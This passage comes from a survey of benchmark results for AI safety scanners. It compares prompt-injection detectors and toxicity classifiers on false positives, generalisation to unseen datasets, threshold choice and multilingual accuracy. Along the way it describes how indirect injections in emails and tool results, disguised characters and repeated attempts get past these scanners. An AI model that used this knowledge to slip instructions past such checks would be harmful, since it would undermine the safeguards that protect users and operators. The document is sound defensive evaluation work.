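The comparison covers seven scanners, three of them trained for it on the benchmark's training texts. The simplest of these three is logistic regression on single words and word pairs, and the other two are the encoders DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The remaining four are off-the-shelf scanners.

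| Scanner | F1, main test set | Harmless security texts flagged, public sources | Harmless security texts flagged, written for the test | Harmless texts flagged, altered formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Protect AI's encoder | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
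| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

Shire and Kim's DeBERTa had the highest F1 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the main test set. But it flagged 31.4% of the stress set, which consists of 872 harmless security-related texts from public sources, including real chatbot conversations. The researchers selected these texts by topic, not because a scanner had flagged them. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 and disagreed only once about whether a text was harmless.

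Most applications would have a false-positive rate below 31%, because few of their users write about system prompts or security. If such texts made up 10% of harmless traffic and the rest resembled the main test set, DeBERTa would flag about 4.3% of harmless requests. The rate would be much higher for a help desk that answers developers' questions about chatbots.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem of false positives on security texts. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the security texts from public sources. None of the three scanners they had trained met both targets. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest average false-positive rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-frequency model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

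Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would clear very few of the harmless security texts that DeBERTa wrongly flags, because it gives most of them a score of at least 0.9. In one training run, 32.1% of the harmless security texts scored at least 0.9 and 62.8% scored at most 0.1, with only about 5% in between.

This result covers only the three scanners that Shire and Kim trained. At its default threshold, Protect AI's encoder flagged 8.3% of the public security texts, which met the 10% target, but it caught only 85.8% of attacks and its F1 was 0.904. Setting the threshold to 0.002, which the researchers chose to maximise F1, raised F1 only to 0.929 and made the scanner flag more harmless text. The F1 target is also harder for Protect AI's scanner to meet because the other three had trained on texts from the same sources as the test.

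Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.9% of the attacks, probably in part because Meta defines an attack narrowly. The scanner targets explicit attempts to override instructions, and Shire and Kim classify only 29% of their attacks as direct overrides. They tested it only at its default threshold, and a lower one might have caught more.

### Why over-defense is hard to train away

Some of the false positives come from vocabulary alone. Shire and Kim wrote keyword rules as a baseline. On the main test set, the rules caught 3.5% of attacks and flagged none of its harmless texts, but they flagged 22.9% of the harmless security texts. The word-frequency model had similarly learned large weights for "disregard", "hidden" and "system".

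Instruction-like phrasing makes false positives more common. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public security texts that contained phrasing such as a request that the model play a role, compared with 24.7% of the others. People often ask chatbots to play roles for ordinary reasons, such as practising for job interviews.

An obvious remedy is to train on more harmless texts of this kind. Shire and Kim added 419 of them, written in a style similar to the test texts they had written themselves, and retrained both encoders. The results depended almost entirely on where the test texts came from:

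| Harmless security texts flagged | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, texts written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, texts from public sources | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, texts written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, texts from public sources | 46.1% | 39.0% |

F1 on the main test set hardly changed. A developer who tested the retrained DeBERTa only on the written texts would conclude that over-defense had disappeared, but the scanner would still block almost a third of the security questions that people had actually asked. Increasing the number of added texts from 100 to 419 produced no clear trend in the public-source rate. Shire and Kim did not try adding harmless texts that resemble the public ones, which might work better.

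This result matters for PIGuard because Li and colleagues, who developed it, also used additional harmless examples to try to reduce over-defense. They built a test set, NotInject, of 339 harmless texts containing words that often appear in attacks. PIGuard's training made it more robust to this kind of text. But a language model wrote the NotInject texts around chosen trigger words, and Shire and Kim mention that Li and colleagues themselves thought the set might underestimate over-defense on realistic prompts. PIGuard was not among the seven scanners in PIDS-Bench, so how it would perform there is unknown.

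NotInject also doesn't measure whether a scanner detects attacks, so a scanner that never flagged anything would score 100%. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a preprint about their company's own scanner, collects published results for this test. Llama Guard 3 flagged one of the 339 texts, for a score of 99.7%, while Lakera Guard, a commercial injection scanner, flagged 42 and scored 87.6%. Llama Guard looks for harmful content instead of injections, so a word like "ignore" is unlikely to trigger it.

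### New formats, subjects and disguises

Scanners that check tool results often have to read structured data, and PIDS-Bench suggests that format alone can cause false alarms. Shire and Kim took 333 of the harmless security texts and made three altered versions of each. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of the texts when they were wrapped in JSON, a common format for tool results, 79.6% when they were surrounded by other text, and 91.8% when they were given an opening that resembled a system prompt.

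DeBERTa flagged 38.3% of all harmless security texts in their original form, so the new formats roughly doubled its rate. The experiment doesn't show how often the scanner would flag a weather report in JSON, because every text was about security or instructions. Developers who plan to scan tool results should test the scanner on harmless results from their own tools.

The scanners failed on different subjects and in different ways, which an average over the four subjects would hide. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language, but only 43.5% of those phrased in the language of programming. The word-frequency model caught 91.6% of the programming attacks, but flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts.

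By contrast, the type of attack made little difference. On the test set with a more even mix of six attack types, both encoders caught at least 95.8% of each type, from direct overrides to attacks inside tool calls. Some of these rates are probably too high, because GPT-4o mini wrote many of the tool and encoding attacks in both the training and test data.

DeBERTa caught 98.7% of attacks that used disguised characters, but its training data had included the same kinds of disguise. The test therefore shows that a scanner can learn to recognise kinds of disguise it has seen before. It doesn't measure how well the scanner handles new ones, which evasion experiments address.

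### Leaving one dataset out

Researchers usually split each dataset into a training part and a test part, so the scanner is trained on texts from every source in the test. A scanner can then score well by recognising where a text came from. For example, if all the harmless emails in the training data come from one company's archive, a classifier can learn that texts that look like this company's emails are harmless. It can then get nearly all of the company's emails in the test right while having learned very little about attacks.

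Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, checked for this by testing each classifier on a dataset left out of its training. With three datasets, for example, this means training a classifier on each pair and testing it on the third. The method is well established in other areas of machine learning, but Fomin argues that researchers had not adopted it for classifying attacks on language models.

The study used 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two similar datasets for testing. It classified the texts with linear probes, which apply logistic regression to a language model's activations. With ordinary cross-validation, where every source appears in both training and test data, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn, the area fell to 0.912. Across four language models from three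 families, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which make the difference easier to see:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | attacks and harmless texts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | attacks and harmless texts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
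| Enron | harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | attacks and harmless texts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | attacks and harmless texts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

For Enron, the fall in accuracy means that the false-positive rate on office emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. An email assistant with that scanner would flag about one harmless message in six. The gap for SafeGuard was only 1.2 points, so a developer can't estimate a scanner's accuracy on new text by subtracting a standard amount from its published score.

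Leaving out a dataset can also make a test too pessimistic. Nearly all the texts in the two other datasets with emails in Fomin's collection are attacks. Without Enron, the training data had few harmless emails, so the probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks. Datasets with a single label don't explain the whole gap, though, since it still averaged 12.5 points in five datasets that mix attacks and harmless texts.

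Fomin also looked for the features behind this reliance on particular datasets. A sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into a large number of more interpretable features, provided the features for a second classifier. Fomin then measured how much of each feature's weight survived when one dataset was missing:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

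For example, if a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier and its lowest weight after leaving out a dataset is 0.3, its retention is 0.15. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and affects the result, since 0.3 would give 14% and 0.7 would give 56%.

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the area under the curve changed by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Another classifier could tell which of the 18 datasets a text came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so the texts contained many other clues to their source. These results don't establish that the shortcuts account for 28% of the classifier's accuracy, or even that they cause the gap.

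Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and removing the directions in the activations that best identify a dataset. The best remedy raised accuracy on datasets left out of training by 0.7 points. Removing the dataset directions did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to detect attacks.

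### Instructions hidden in documents

Fomin, of the AI security company Zenity, also ran several scanners on the same collection. One was just Llama 3.1 8B prompted to judge whether a text was safe. The table gives detection rates, except in the last row.

| Type of text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
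| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results | not tested | not tested | 21.5% | 99.2% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The three existing scanners caught only 7% to 37% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, code or tables. In a separate comparison, Protect AI's encoder caught 8.0% of indirect injections, although it had caught 85.8% of the mostly direct attacks in PIDS-Bench. A scanner from deepset caught more than 99.9% of indirect injections but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

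Llama Guard looks for harmful content, which a hidden instruction need not contain, so its low score is unsurprising. The judge also scored low, but its score depended heavily on its prompt. Fomin tried four prompts on a smaller set, and detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93% assigned the model the role of a security analyst, but it also led the model to flag 18.9% of harmless texts overall and 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

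The probe's advantage also depends on the threshold. In the table it catches far more indirect injections than Prompt Guard 2, but it flags 17 times as many harmless texts. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until both flagged 0.4% of harmless texts, the probe caught 20.5% of indirect injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says the probe beats Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates. The probe does beat Llama Guard and the judge, catching 60.4% and 64.9% of indirect injections at their respective false-positive rates.

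The dataset of tool results contains only attacks, so the probe's 99.2% there does not measure how often it flags harmless tool results. A probe on another language model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none of the same attacks. Fomin did not test Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard on this dataset because their input formats have no place for descriptions of tools, though a developer could give either scanner the text of a tool result on its own.

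Prompt Guard 2's perfect score for password extraction has a similar weakness. Every text in that dataset includes the same system prompt, which tells the assistant to guard a password. Prompt Guard 2 read the system prompt together with the user's message, so it may have been reacting to the system prompt. Protect AI's scanner also scored 100%, and its makers warn that it gives false positives on system prompts.

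### The best scanner changes with the test

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares several types of scanner on three test sets from sources outside the scanners' training data. The first combines harmful requests with ordinary instructions, the second combines injections with harmless texts from NotInject, and the third uses the Qualifire dataset. Akinrele and Gowda did not use any of these texts to choose features or thresholds.

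No scanner was best on every test. Fine-tuned encoders did best overall, including on the set of harmful requests, but a simple word-frequency model remained competitive on the set with NotInject's texts. An encoder's better general language ability doesn't guarantee an advantage on harmless text full of suspicious words, at least when it was trained on a small collection of attacks.

They also tested a set of weighted rules for detecting attempts to override instructions or imitate a system message. An override attempt adds 3.6 points to a text's score, and a request to encode the output adds 2.8. If both appear, the score rises by another 2, to 8.4. A text that merely discusses prompt injection can lose a point. Combining the rules with an encoder modestly improved results on some tests. Unlike an encoder, the rules also show an operator exactly which pattern raised the score.

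A single scanner's detection rate can vary widely between test sets. Prompt Guard 2, for example, caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private benchmark and 36.9% in PIDS-Bench. In the published results that Goehausen and Sousa collected, it caught all the attacks in a set from Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password. These figures are compatible because the tests contain different attacks.

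### Very low false-positive rates

Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield to work at the low false-positive rates that a busy application needs. Their scanner is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, much larger than Protect AI's or Meta's encoders. If one text in a thousand were an attack and the false-positive rate were 0.1%, about 40% of PromptShield's alarms would be correct, compared with about 9% for Meta's first Prompt Guard. These estimates use the detection rates given earlier, at which PromptShield misses a third of attacks.

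Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of harmless text. One false alarm among NotInject's 339 texts gives a rate of 0.3%. If a scanner raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb. A tester would therefore need about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms to show that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

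Even then, the result applies only to similar text. At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of the instructions in one dataset it had not trained on and 17.4% of the Enron emails. An operator who set the threshold using the instructions would see far more text flagged when the application started reading email. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

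### Comparing scanners at matched thresholds

Scanners' detection rates can't be compared fairly without their false-positive rates. Suppose one vendor reports that its scanner detects 90% of attacks, and another reports 80%. The first scanner may just have a lower threshold for flagging text. If it flags 5% of harmless text and the second flags only 0.5%, the second might well detect more than 90% of attacks with its threshold lowered to give the same 5% false-positive rate. When Goehausen and Sousa collected published results for injection scanners, the false-positive rate was the measure they found least often.

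Employees of Constellation Network, the company behind a scanner called Gate, wrote a preprint comparing Gate with its competitors. The company has a commercial interest in the results, but the method is useful. They take a competitor's published false-positive rate on a dataset, set Gate's threshold to give the same rate on that dataset, and compare the two scanners at that rate.

On ILION-Bench, a set of 400 texts with a role-playing structure, comparing Gate and Lakera Guard at the same false-positive rate reversed their order. At the threshold that Goehausen and Sousa used for all datasets, Gate had an F1 of 74.6%, below Lakera Guard's 80.9%, but Lakera Guard flagged 29.5% of the harmless texts. At that false-positive rate, Gate's F1 rose to 83.9%. Another scanner, ILION, had an F1 of 85.2% with a false-positive rate of 7.9%. Gate's F1 at that rate was slightly lower, at 83.6%.

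Lakera Guard's reported false-positive rate varies widely between test sets. According to Goehausen and Sousa, Lakera advertises rates as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, based on an internal benchmark and a scanner adjusted for each customer. Other researchers measured 12.4% on NotInject and 29.5% on ILION-Bench. These figures could all be accurate, but a buyer couldn't use the advertised one to compare Lakera Guard with a scanner tested on different text.

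Matching false-positive rates doesn't make a comparison completely fair. Goehausen and Sousa tested Gate with ordinary cross-validation, so it had trained on other texts from the same datasets. Fomin's results suggest that this can raise a score by many points. Goehausen and Sousa also tested Gate with one dataset at a time left out of training, and its score on ILION-Bench was well below its average. But their comparisons with competitors use the ordinary cross-validation scores.

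The preprint also discloses some choices that favour Gate. Its authors picked the matching thresholds on the same texts they used to calculate the scores. For competitors other than Lakera, they published a matched comparison only if the new threshold improved Gate's result. For three datasets where Lakera Guard's false-positive rate was unknown, they set Gate's at 1%. On one of these datasets, Gate scored 99.5% and Lakera Guard 69.3%, but without Lakera Guard's false-positive rate, the effect of the threshold on the 30-point difference is unknown.

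An independent tester could avoid most of these problems by running every scanner on the same new texts, choosing thresholds on a separate set of harmless texts, and reporting the detection rate at several false-positive rates. A scanner that returns only a verdict has one fixed false-positive rate, so the tester would have to adjust the other scanners' thresholds to match it.

### What a fixed test leaves out

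Public test sets become less informative with age. Goehausen and Sousa think several popular ones are almost certainly in the training data of modern language models, including those that scanners are built on. Leaving a dataset out of the scanner's own training doesn't help if the underlying model was already trained on it. Attacks written after the model's training ended would be a better test.

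PIDS-Bench contains only single messages in English, so it doesn't measure how its scanners handle other languages or attacks spread over a conversation. It also gives no attack success rates, because it tests scanners alone.

The biggest gap in fixed tests is that their attacks never change. Fomin notes that a scanner can do well on unfamiliar datasets and still fail against someone who designs attacks to evade it. Even an unskilled attacker can try more than once. If a scanner catches 95% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who learns from each failure could need far fewer attempts.

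## Toxicity scanners on labelled test sets

People often disagree about which texts a toxicity scanner should flag. Each label in a test set records somebody's judgment under a particular policy, so a scanner's score measures its accuracy against that policy. The same scanner can get quite different scores on the same messages if two operators label them under different policies.

### Disagreement over the labels

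Annotators disagree most about the texts that matter most to a moderator. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators independently labelled every post in a test set from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in the safe group but disagreed on 31 posts in the random group, 120 in the near-moderated group and 163 in the moderated group. Most of these disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance or threats. The two annotators settled 21 of them by discussion, and a third annotator decided the other 293.

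Raw agreement can look high just because most texts are harmless. Researchers therefore often report a statistic such as kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each call 90% of texts harmless, they would agree on 82% of texts by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.5. In their paper on HiveTraceGuard-Pro, Oblakov and colleagues list kappas of 0.55 to 0.72 for the data behind WildGuard, a scanner for harmful content. They have no kappa for their own training data because they took its labels from existing datasets. They describe their categories as "one deployment policy" and regard what counts as unsafe in politics or religion as a product decision.

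*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives three reasons why annotators disagree, with examples from language models used as annotators. Some annotators make mistakes, such as judging the user's request when the task is to judge the answer. Some policies are ambiguous, for instance about answers that decline to give dangerous information but explain how to search for it. Annotators also have different values, which affects how they label factual answers about sex. Better instructions could reduce the mistakes and the ambiguity, but annotators with different values would still disagree.

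In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers images as well as text, Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and a third scanner often disagreed about whether requests and answers were safe. The researchers therefore labelled an item clearly safe or clearly unsafe only when all three agreed, and used three intermediate levels for the rest.

### Perspective and dialect bias

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was the standard toxicity scanner for most of the past decade. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. It launched in 2017 and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. It is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.

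Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective API. They found that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity didn't match its instructions to annotators. The definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions let annotators apply the label if either part was true. A rude comment that would drive nobody away could therefore be labelled toxic in the training data without meeting the definition.

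Many researchers also used the score for things it was not designed to measure. One study cited by Hartmann and colleagues compared it with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, and no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. Jigsaw retrained the model without clear notice. Other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

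Perspective disproportionately flagged text in African-American English. Sap and colleagues had documented the same pattern in academic classifiers in 2019. The cause could be who the annotators were, what Jigsaw told them to do or which texts they saw, but Jigsaw didn't document its annotation process well enough for outsiders to tell. In its own early tests, Jigsaw had found a related fault: harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity.

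An overall false-positive rate can hide this kind of bias. Suppose a scanner flags 10% of harmless messages in one dialect and 2% of all other harmless messages. If the dialect makes up a tenth of the harmless messages, the overall rate is 2.8%, which doesn't reveal that the scanner flags harmless messages in that dialect five times as often as the rest.

Later test sets made some of these failures easier to find. HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) tests particular kinds of hateful and harmless text separately. One kind is reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves. Perspective flagged these too often. ToxicChat (Lin et al., 2023) uses messages that people sent to a chatbot, which can differ a lot from the online comments Perspective was built for.

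Perspective's errors also entered other test sets. Researchers used its scores to label training data, then graded the resulting classifiers against Perspective or benchmarks it had labelled. A classifier that copied Perspective's bias against a dialect would score well on such a test.

### Two comparisons from September 2026

Two recent papers compare many current scanners, and in both the researchers include one of their own. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 scanners on 44 datasets, which they sorted into 19 groups. Their scanner, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, has 0.6 billion parameters and came third with an overall score of 0.743, behind scanners with 8 billion parameters (0.764) and 2 billion (0.755). Three of the groups contain test sets that the researchers wrote and used during development. On the 16 public groups, HiveTraceGuard-Pro scored 0.715 and came fifth.

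The overall score is the geometric mean of the 19 group scores, so one poor result has a limited effect. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 0.108 on one group and still reached 0.726 overall. Scores near zero in many groups bring the mean close to zero. Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.0006 overall, probably because it is designed to detect prompt injections and most of the datasets test for harmful content.

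Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard, their scanner that judges how well each label explains a text, with 12 others. It had the highest average F1 over six datasets, at 0.849, but WildGuard was almost level at 0.848. Three scanners appear in both papers on the same three datasets:

| F1 reported by Oblakov / Lek | OpenAI Moderation | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.790 / 0.791 | 0.678 / 0.678 | 0.299 / 0.540 |
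| WildGuard | 0.727 / 0.726 | 0.841 / 0.841 | 0.435 / 0.706 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 0.661 / 0.661 | 0.863 / 0.864 | 0.549 / 0.644 |

The two teams got nearly identical results on the OpenAI Moderation prompts and the BeaverTails answers. On ToxicChat, their figures differ by 9 to 27 points, and they disagree about whether WildGuard or Qwen3Guard is better. Since their other results match so closely, the teams probably used different parts of ToxicChat or counted different labels as unsafe. As with injection scanners, the ranking changes with the test. Llama Guard 3 is the best of the three on OpenAI Moderation and the worst on BeaverTails.

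The threshold also affects which scanner scores best. Lek and colleagues calculated F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard had a larger area than LLaDA-Guard (0.898 against 0.845) but a lower F1 (0.689 against 0.776). Qwen3Guard was better at ranking toxic texts above harmless ones, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it on this dataset. An operator who can tune the threshold on labelled messages might therefore get better results from Qwen3Guard.

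LLaDA-Guard's scores were closer to true probabilities. If a scanner gives a group of verdicts 90% confidence and 70% of them are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The average gap over seven datasets was 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, 0.095 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard. A smaller gap makes a threshold easier to interpret, but a scanner with well-calibrated scores can still rank texts poorly.

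Lek and colleagues also tested whether their unusual method produced their results. When they asked the same model directly for a verdict, its average F1 over five datasets was 4.1 points lower. But they had trained the model to reconstruct text, so this comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with ordinary training.

Oblakov and colleagues checked whether their scanner's training data included the test texts. They searched 736,803 training texts for word sequences that also appeared in the tests. The overlap was 27.1% for their Russian injection set, 21.3% for the prompts in Aegis 2.0 (an English safety dataset), 10.0% for S-Eval (a set of jailbreaks) and 3.2% for ToxicChat. Removing exact matches from Aegis 2.0 left F1 at 0.823, and a much stricter filter lowered it to 0.809. Removing the affected category from S-Eval lowered detection from 80.6% to 78.4%.

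The overlap therefore seems to have had little effect on these scores. But the search couldn't detect translated text. It found an overlap of only 0.07% for the English injection set, which is a translation of the same items as the Russian set. The audit covered only the training data of the paper's own scanner, so overlap may have raised the other scanners' scores by more or less.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

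Toxicity scanners also show a form of over-defense. PHTest consists of requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues used only those that annotators had labelled harmless.

| Scanner | Average F1, six other datasets | Harmless requests flagged, PHTest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.849 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 0.848 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.828 | 19.8% |
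| Granite Guardian, 5 billion | 0.823 | 26.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.780 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.758 | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 0.357 | 2.0% |

WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard have almost the same F1, but WildGuard flags nearly twice as many of these requests. ShieldGemma flags the fewest, largely because it flags little of anything at this threshold.

Some scanners flag more harmless texts as the number of trigger words rises. Lek and colleagues ran them on NotInject, the set of harmless texts with words typical of injections, which has 113 texts each with one, two and three trigger words. Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of texts with one trigger word, 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the texts. The counts are small (Granite Guardian's rose from 2 texts to 12), but the pattern is consistent with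 each trigger word adding to a scanner's score.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro does worse on this kind of text. It flagged 35.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, another set of safe requests with alarming wording, compared with 10.0% for the median scanner. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a test of excessive caution, it flagged 60.7%, compared with a median of 58.3%. Across all the datasets, it flagged 26.8% of harmless texts and missed 15.6% of harmful ones. Many of the harmless texts come from stress tests like these, so it would probably flag a smaller share of harmless texts in ordinary traffic.

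### Scanning the request or the answer

Scanning the request can stop an attack before the model runs. Scanning the answer happens later, but it can catch harmful content even when the request was well disguised.

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how much checking the answer adds to checking the request. Their scanner uses language models to compare requests with known jailbreaks and published attack methods, and answers with those that past jailbreaks produced. They tested it on jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, which they chose for its weak built-in safeguards.

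| Scanner | Jailbreaks missed in the request | Share of the missed jailbreaks caught in the answer | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

The last column follows from the other two:

caught overall = 1 − share missed in the request × (1 − share of those caught in the answer)

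For Llama Guard 4, this is 1 − 0.408 × 0.863 = 0.648. Scanning the answers raised its detection rate by 5.6 points, compared with about 2 points for each of the other two scanners.

The gains may be small because a scanner that doesn't recognise a harmful request often also fails to recognise the harmful answer. AutoDefense, which reads only answers, caught 47.3% of the whole set. If it also caught 47.3% of the jailbreaks that Llama Guard 4 missed in the request, the two together would catch 78.5%. The real figure could be lower if they miss the same attacks.

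GuardrailAgent also uses the answers to improve its check on requests. When it misses a jailbreak in the request but catches it in the answer, it adds the request to its collection of known attacks. Starting with an empty collection, it detected 3.3% of jailbreaks in requests, which rose to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. It learned quickly from attacks that reuse a fixed template and much less from those that vary their wording.

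These are the developers' own results. GuardrailAgent took 6.8 seconds on average to check a request and another 3.6 to check an answer, whereas most of the scanners in the earlier timing comparisons need well under a quarter of a second. It flagged 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, but ChatGPT-5 wrote those requests, so real users might trigger more false alarms. The paper's main results also contain an error. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they show Llama Guard 4 catching 69.4% of jailbreaks in requests but only 69.1% in requests and answers combined. The combined figure counts a jailbreak caught in either place, so it can't be lower than the figure for requests alone.

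Harmful answers can be much rarer than harmful requests, and this makes precision fragile. In the main set of answers that Oblakov and colleagues used, only 61 of 945 (6.5%) are harmful. They ran HiveTraceGuard-Pro on it with two different test programs:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught, of 61 | 51 | 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged, of 884 | 23 | 38 |
| Precision | 0.689 | 0.568 |
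| F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |

Fifteen more false alarms and one more miss lowered precision by 12 points. On a balanced set, the same error rates would have lowered precision only from 0.97 to 0.95.

The scanner did much worse on a second set of answers, which Oblakov and colleagues held back until they had finished development. It flagged 40 of the 71 harmless answers (56%), compared with about 4% in the main set. These answers were responses to jailbreak attempts and often continued the role-play without saying anything harmful. More than half of the false alarms were on refusals. The scanner also received each answer without the request, which may have made harmless role-play harder to recognise.

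Including the request can make a scanner flag safe answers. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. The answers were equally safe in both pairings, but Qwen3Guard flagged 42 percentage points more of them when the request was unsafe. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The rate barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate prompt formats for judging requests and answers. A scanner with this bias would often block a model's refusal of a harmful request.

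### Accuracy across languages

A scanner trained mainly on English can be much less accurate in another language. In tests by Oblakov and colleagues, WildGuard detected 90.9% of the English attacks in Aya Red-teaming but only 73.6% of the Russian ones. On the requests in RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity dataset, its F1 was 0.945 in English and 0.645 in Russian. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, built for many languages, detected 90.7% of the English attacks in Aya and 92.6% of the Russian ones. Its F1 on the RTP-LX requests fell only from 0.912 in English to 0.863 in Russian.

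Training a scanner in the target languages can nearly close the gap with English. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a scanner for English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 on requests was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 across the other ten, and the gap on answers was even smaller. These results come from the developers' own tests, and the average could hide a weak result in one language.

Languages with little training data remain difficult. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two scanners with human judgments of answers to 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages:

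| Agreement with human labels | Korean | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 100% | 86% | 86% | 70% |
| Gemma Guard | 88% | 80% | 76% | 64% |

The 70% for Swahili is based on only 50 prompts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 56% to 81%. The annotators read every answer in a Korean translation by GPT-5, so some of the disagreement outside Korean may come from the translation.

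*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of scanners it tested scored highest in English. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 0.973 in English, but the paper warns that such results don't carry over to languages with less training data.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. At a threshold of 0.7, which researchers often used, the scanner would flag the English insult and pass the Hindi one.

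A scanner can have a low false-positive rate in a language because it flags almost nothing in that language. *BabelSafe* (2026), a comparison of 11 multilingual scanners, therefore highlights the best false-positive rates only among scanners that catch at least half of the harmful texts.

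## Methods and test results for personal-data and groundedness scanners

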